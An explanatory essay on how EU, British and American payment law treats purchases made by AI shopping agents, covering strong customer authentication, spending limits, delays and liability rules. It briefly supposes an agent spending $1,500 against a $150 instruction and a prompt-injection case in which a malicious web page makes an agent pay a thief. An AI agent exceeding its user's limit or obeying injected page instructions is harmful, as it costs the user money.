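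This right makes the merchant bear more of the cost of an agent's mistakes, which gives the merchant more reason to show the buyer the basket first. It doesn't cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates or concert tickets, which are expensive and which people may well want agents to buy quickly. Confirmation matters more when the buyer can't cancel afterwards.

The PSR regulates payments, so it leaves open the older question of whether an agent's click on a button marked "order with obligation to pay" counts as the customer's own acknowledgement.

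### How the PSR tries to prevent avoidance

Merchants have avoided strong customer authentication (SCA) mainly by labelling payments as types the rule doesn't cover. According to the April text, merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) and telephone orders "are subject to abusive reliance" because companies understand the terms differently. The text addresses this mainly by defining both terms.

The exemption for telephone and mail orders requires the buyer to place the order by non-electronic means, though everything afterwards can be digital. A website that codes its online orders as telephone orders would clearly break this rule. An AI agent that phones a shop and reads out a card number in a synthetic voice is a harder case. The exemption probably doesn't apply, because the order comes from software running in a data centre, but the employee who answers the phone may not know that the caller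 is a machine.

The PSR also requires SCA at the moments when a later payment becomes possible without the buyer:

- when the buyer sets up a mandate for MITs remotely and the payment provider is involved
- when the buyer orders a new or replacement card token remotely
- when the buyer raises a spending limit

These checks matter for agents because a thief who can enrol an agent doesn't need to defeat a check on each purchase. The first check may have a gap because it applies only when the payment provider takes part in setting up the mandate. A merchant might try to set up the mandate without the provider and contact the bank later. The regulation's introduction describes SCA at set-up without this condition, which would help a regulator argue for a strict reading.

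That introduction also condemns using an acquirer outside the EU to avoid SCA. Such passages guide courts but don't create duties by themselves, and the PSR has no equivalent of RBI's rule that domestic sales must go through a domestic acquirer.

Technology companies and card networks that fail to provide the services needed for SCA must compensate the merchant or payment provider for the direct loss, up to the value of the transaction, so they have a financial reason to cooperate. If a wallet company collects and checks the buyer's fingerprint itself, the buyer's bank must have an outsourcing agreement with it. The bank could use that agreement to insist that the wallet's screen clearly shows the shop and the amount, although the PSR doesn't require the screen to show the goods.

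### Rules that remove checks

The PSR limits what banks may ask when a customer pays through a payment initiation service, a company that places bank transfers for customers who hold their accounts elsewhere. Banks have a reason to make these competitors' payments awkward, so the PSR bans a list of obstacles. For example, a bank may not check the permission the customer gave the other company, or require one SCA to confirm the request and a second to make the payment.

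An AI agent that orders transfers from a customer's account closely fits the definition of such a service. If the agent's provider has a licence, a bank worried about the agent could not add a screen to ask the customer, "Did you really allow this company to act for you?" The regulation rules out this confirmation because banks might have used it to protect their own business. The bank would still authenticate the payment, unless an exemption applied, and it could act on suspected fraud.

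In return, the customer gets a page in the bank's app that lists each company with continuing permission, what the permission is for and how long it lasts. The customer can withdraw permission there at any time, free of charge, and the agent provider can't hide this option because it is in the bank's app. The bank must not design the page to manipulate customers or urge them to withdraw permission.

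Licensed companies also have duties that suit AI agents well. They need the user's consent and may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment. A company without a licence may not offer the service.

A provider might try to avoid a licence by claiming to be a commercial agent, meaning someone authorised to negotiate or conclude a purchase for only one side. This claim is plausible if the provider works purely for the buyer, but harder to make if it also takes a fee from shops for each sale. The EBA must publish guidelines on this exclusion within a year of the PSR's entry into force.

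### Spending limits and the four-hour delay

An ordinary spending limit may be the strongest new tool for people who use agents. PSD2 allows a customer and a bank to agree on one, but the PSR will require payment providers to offer limits, either per payment or for a period, as the customer prefers. The provider may not change the limit on its own and must refuse any payment order that exceeds it.

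A customer can have different limits for different payment instruments. The PSR refers to a card token as a "tokenised payment instrument", so a bank could reasonably let a customer set a limit of €200 a week for the agent's token and a much higher one for the card. If the agent misread an instruction or followed instructions on a malicious web page, it could waste at most €200 that week. The bank would enforce the limit, and a bank usually loses less than the agent's provider when a limit blocks a purchase.

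Raising a limit remotely requires SCA, and the increase then takes effect after a delay of four hours by default. The bank must tell the customer when somebody requests the increase and again when the delay ends. The delay is mainly a defence against scams. A caller who persuades a victim to raise a limit from €500 to €5,000 has to keep up the deception for four hours, during which the victim may talk to a relative or read the bank's message.

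The delay also gives an agent's user time to reconsider. A fan who discovers at 9.55 a.m. that a concert ticket costs more than the agent's limit can't raise the limit before sales open at 10. Some fans will regret missing the ticket, and others will later be glad they didn't buy it.

Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it. The first opt-out takes effect only after the four-hour wait, so a scammer can't avoid the wait by asking a customer to opt out at the start of a call. But a customer who has already opted out has no delay on any later increase. Agent providers will have a reason to suggest opting out during enrolment, perhaps by telling customers that it will keep them from missing bargains. If most customers accept, the delay will remain in law but protect very few of them. SCA would still apply to each increase, even for customers who had opted out of the delay.

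It is less clear whether these limits will stop charges that a merchant initiates under a mandate. The Reserve Bank of India exempted such charges from customers' other limits. The PSR has no such express exemption, but it describes the limits mostly in terms of orders that the payer places. If a bank left merchant-initiated charges outside the limits, agent providers would have another reason to prefer those charges.

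### The exemptions the EBA has yet to write

The PSR leaves the size and conditions of the SCA exemptions to technical standards. The EBA must submit drafts within a year of entry into force (by about February 2028 on the timetable above), and the Commission then adopts them. Each exemption must be based on the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer. Only the last criterion is new.

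When it writes the standards, the EBA must also balance fraud risk against "the consumer experience", particularly for low-value payments. This gives merchants and agent providers a legal argument for higher thresholds. If the EBA raised the low-value limit from €30 to €50, an agent could make many more routine purchases without a check, up to any running limit the EBA set.

It is reasonable to consider people's experience, because a check can stop honest customers from buying what they want. But abandoned checkouts are much easier to count than unwanted purchases, so if the EBA relies on the available numbers, it will see the inconvenience of checks more clearly than the harm they prevent.

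Two provisions limit the use of exemptions for agent purchases. Exemptions will remain optional, so a bank can still demand strong customer authentication when a payment looks risky. The payer's and payee's payment providers must also monitor each transaction for fraud. If the payer's bank can't show that both did so, it must refund the payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. A provider that exempts more agent purchases will therefore have to keep good evidence of how it checked them.

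The PSR also makes SCA easier for some people. Today the two elements must come from different categories. Under the PSR, two bodily traits can be enough if the provider shows that they are independent. Banks also cannot require customers to own a smartphone for SCA unless they chose an app-only service. Making the check quicker may do more to preserve it than a strict rule would.

### Britain's move to outcome-based authentication

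British law still contains the PSD2 rules that applied before Brexit, so the rules for the overnight purchase are currently much the same in London as in Dublin. The PSR will not apply in Britain. Britain's regulator, the FCA, set out further plans in October 2026 and is moving towards outcome-based authentication, in which the regulator specifies the result it wants, such as low fraud, and each payment provider chooses how to achieve it.

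Britain's rules for contactless cards are a preview of how agent payments could be regulated. In March 2026 the FCA removed the fixed £100 limit on contactless payments and let providers set their own. A bank that sets its limit too high pays for the extra fraud, because it generally has to refund customers for payments they did not authorise.

An outcome-based rule would suit agents better than dynamic linking does. A bank could accept a buyer's fingerprint on Monday as approval for a purchase below £150, then let the payment through on Thursday after checking the price, even though the buyer had not approved a specific amount. The bank could also require a new approval for an unfamiliar shop without waiting for a regulator to add that case to a list.

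The weakness is that the bank will manage whatever outcome the regulator measures. Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases, of which one is fraudulent and 20 are wrong in other ways, such as trail shoes instead of road shoes. If the FCA counts only fraudulent payments, the bank's failure rate is 0.1%. If it also counts purchases that customers did not want, the rate is 2.1%. A bank could drop every confirmation that catches mistakes and still meet a target based on fraud. The FCA's broader Consumer Duty could fill this gap, but a bank may reasonably say that it doesn't know which shoes its customer wanted.

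Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into approving a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. This rule covers a wider range of scams than the PSR's new refund right, which applies when a criminal poses as the victim's own bank. Neither rule clearly covers a case where a fake shop deceives an agent and the person never sees the shop. The British scheme doesn't cover card payments or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so it wouldn't help with the trail shoes.

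### American law on unauthorised payments

Congress held a hearing on agent payments in September 2026, but for now an American buyer's rights depend largely on statutes from the 1970s, which treat debit and credit cards differently.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and bank accounts. It limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing, and usually to $500 after that. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if somebody else made it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The Act also excludes transfers by anyone the customer has given the card or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission.

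Under the official commentary on the Act's main regulation, this exclusion makes a customer fully liable when a relative or colleague spends more than the customer allowed. Suppose a customer gives an agent access to a debit card and tells it to spend no more than $150, but it spends $1,500. If the agent's provider counts as the person who received access, the customer bears the whole loss, however clear the limit was. The drafters had no reason to consider whether software is a "person", and a court could instead decide that it isn't and that the exclusion doesn't apply.

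The legal treatment of theft through an agent is even less certain. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card by fraud or robbery. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious web page causes the agent to pay the thief, who never obtains the card. The customer could argue that the thief initiated the transfer using the agent as a tool, while the bank could argue that the agent initiated it with access the customer had willingly provided.

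For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that presents a valid token and a recognised provider's signature may well have apparent authority, even when it has exceeded the cardholder's private limit. Card networks can promise cardholders more protection than the statute does, but Visa's rules for agent purchases also suggest that such a purchase would count as authorised.

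American law therefore gives buyers a strong reason to use limits that a bank or wallet enforces, because limits set only in the agent's instructions may not reduce their liability. It gives banks less reason to insist on a confirmation, because a bank bears almost none of the harm if the customer is responsible for whatever the agent does.

The debit-card statute gives stronger protection to payments that recur at regular intervals. The customer must authorise them in writing, which can be electronic, and can stop one by telling the bank at least three business days before it falls due. If the amount varies, the customer is entitled to ten days' notice, or can choose to hear only about payments outside an agreed range. A fixed weekly grocery payment could qualify. The protections probably don't apply to the purchases that are hardest to predict, such as those an agent makes whenever a price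 drops, because they don't recur at regular intervals.

Contract law doesn't require a person to confirm the purchase either. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, gives operators of automated systems a reason to keep a check. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system, and the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it, the person can often undo the transaction by acting promptly and returning the goods.

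A shop whose own sales agent takes an order without a review step therefore risks having to reverse the sale if a customer mistakenly orders size 11 instead of size 10. But the rule covers errors made by individuals, so a customer whose own agent chooses the wrong size while dealing with the shop's agent probably can't rely on it.
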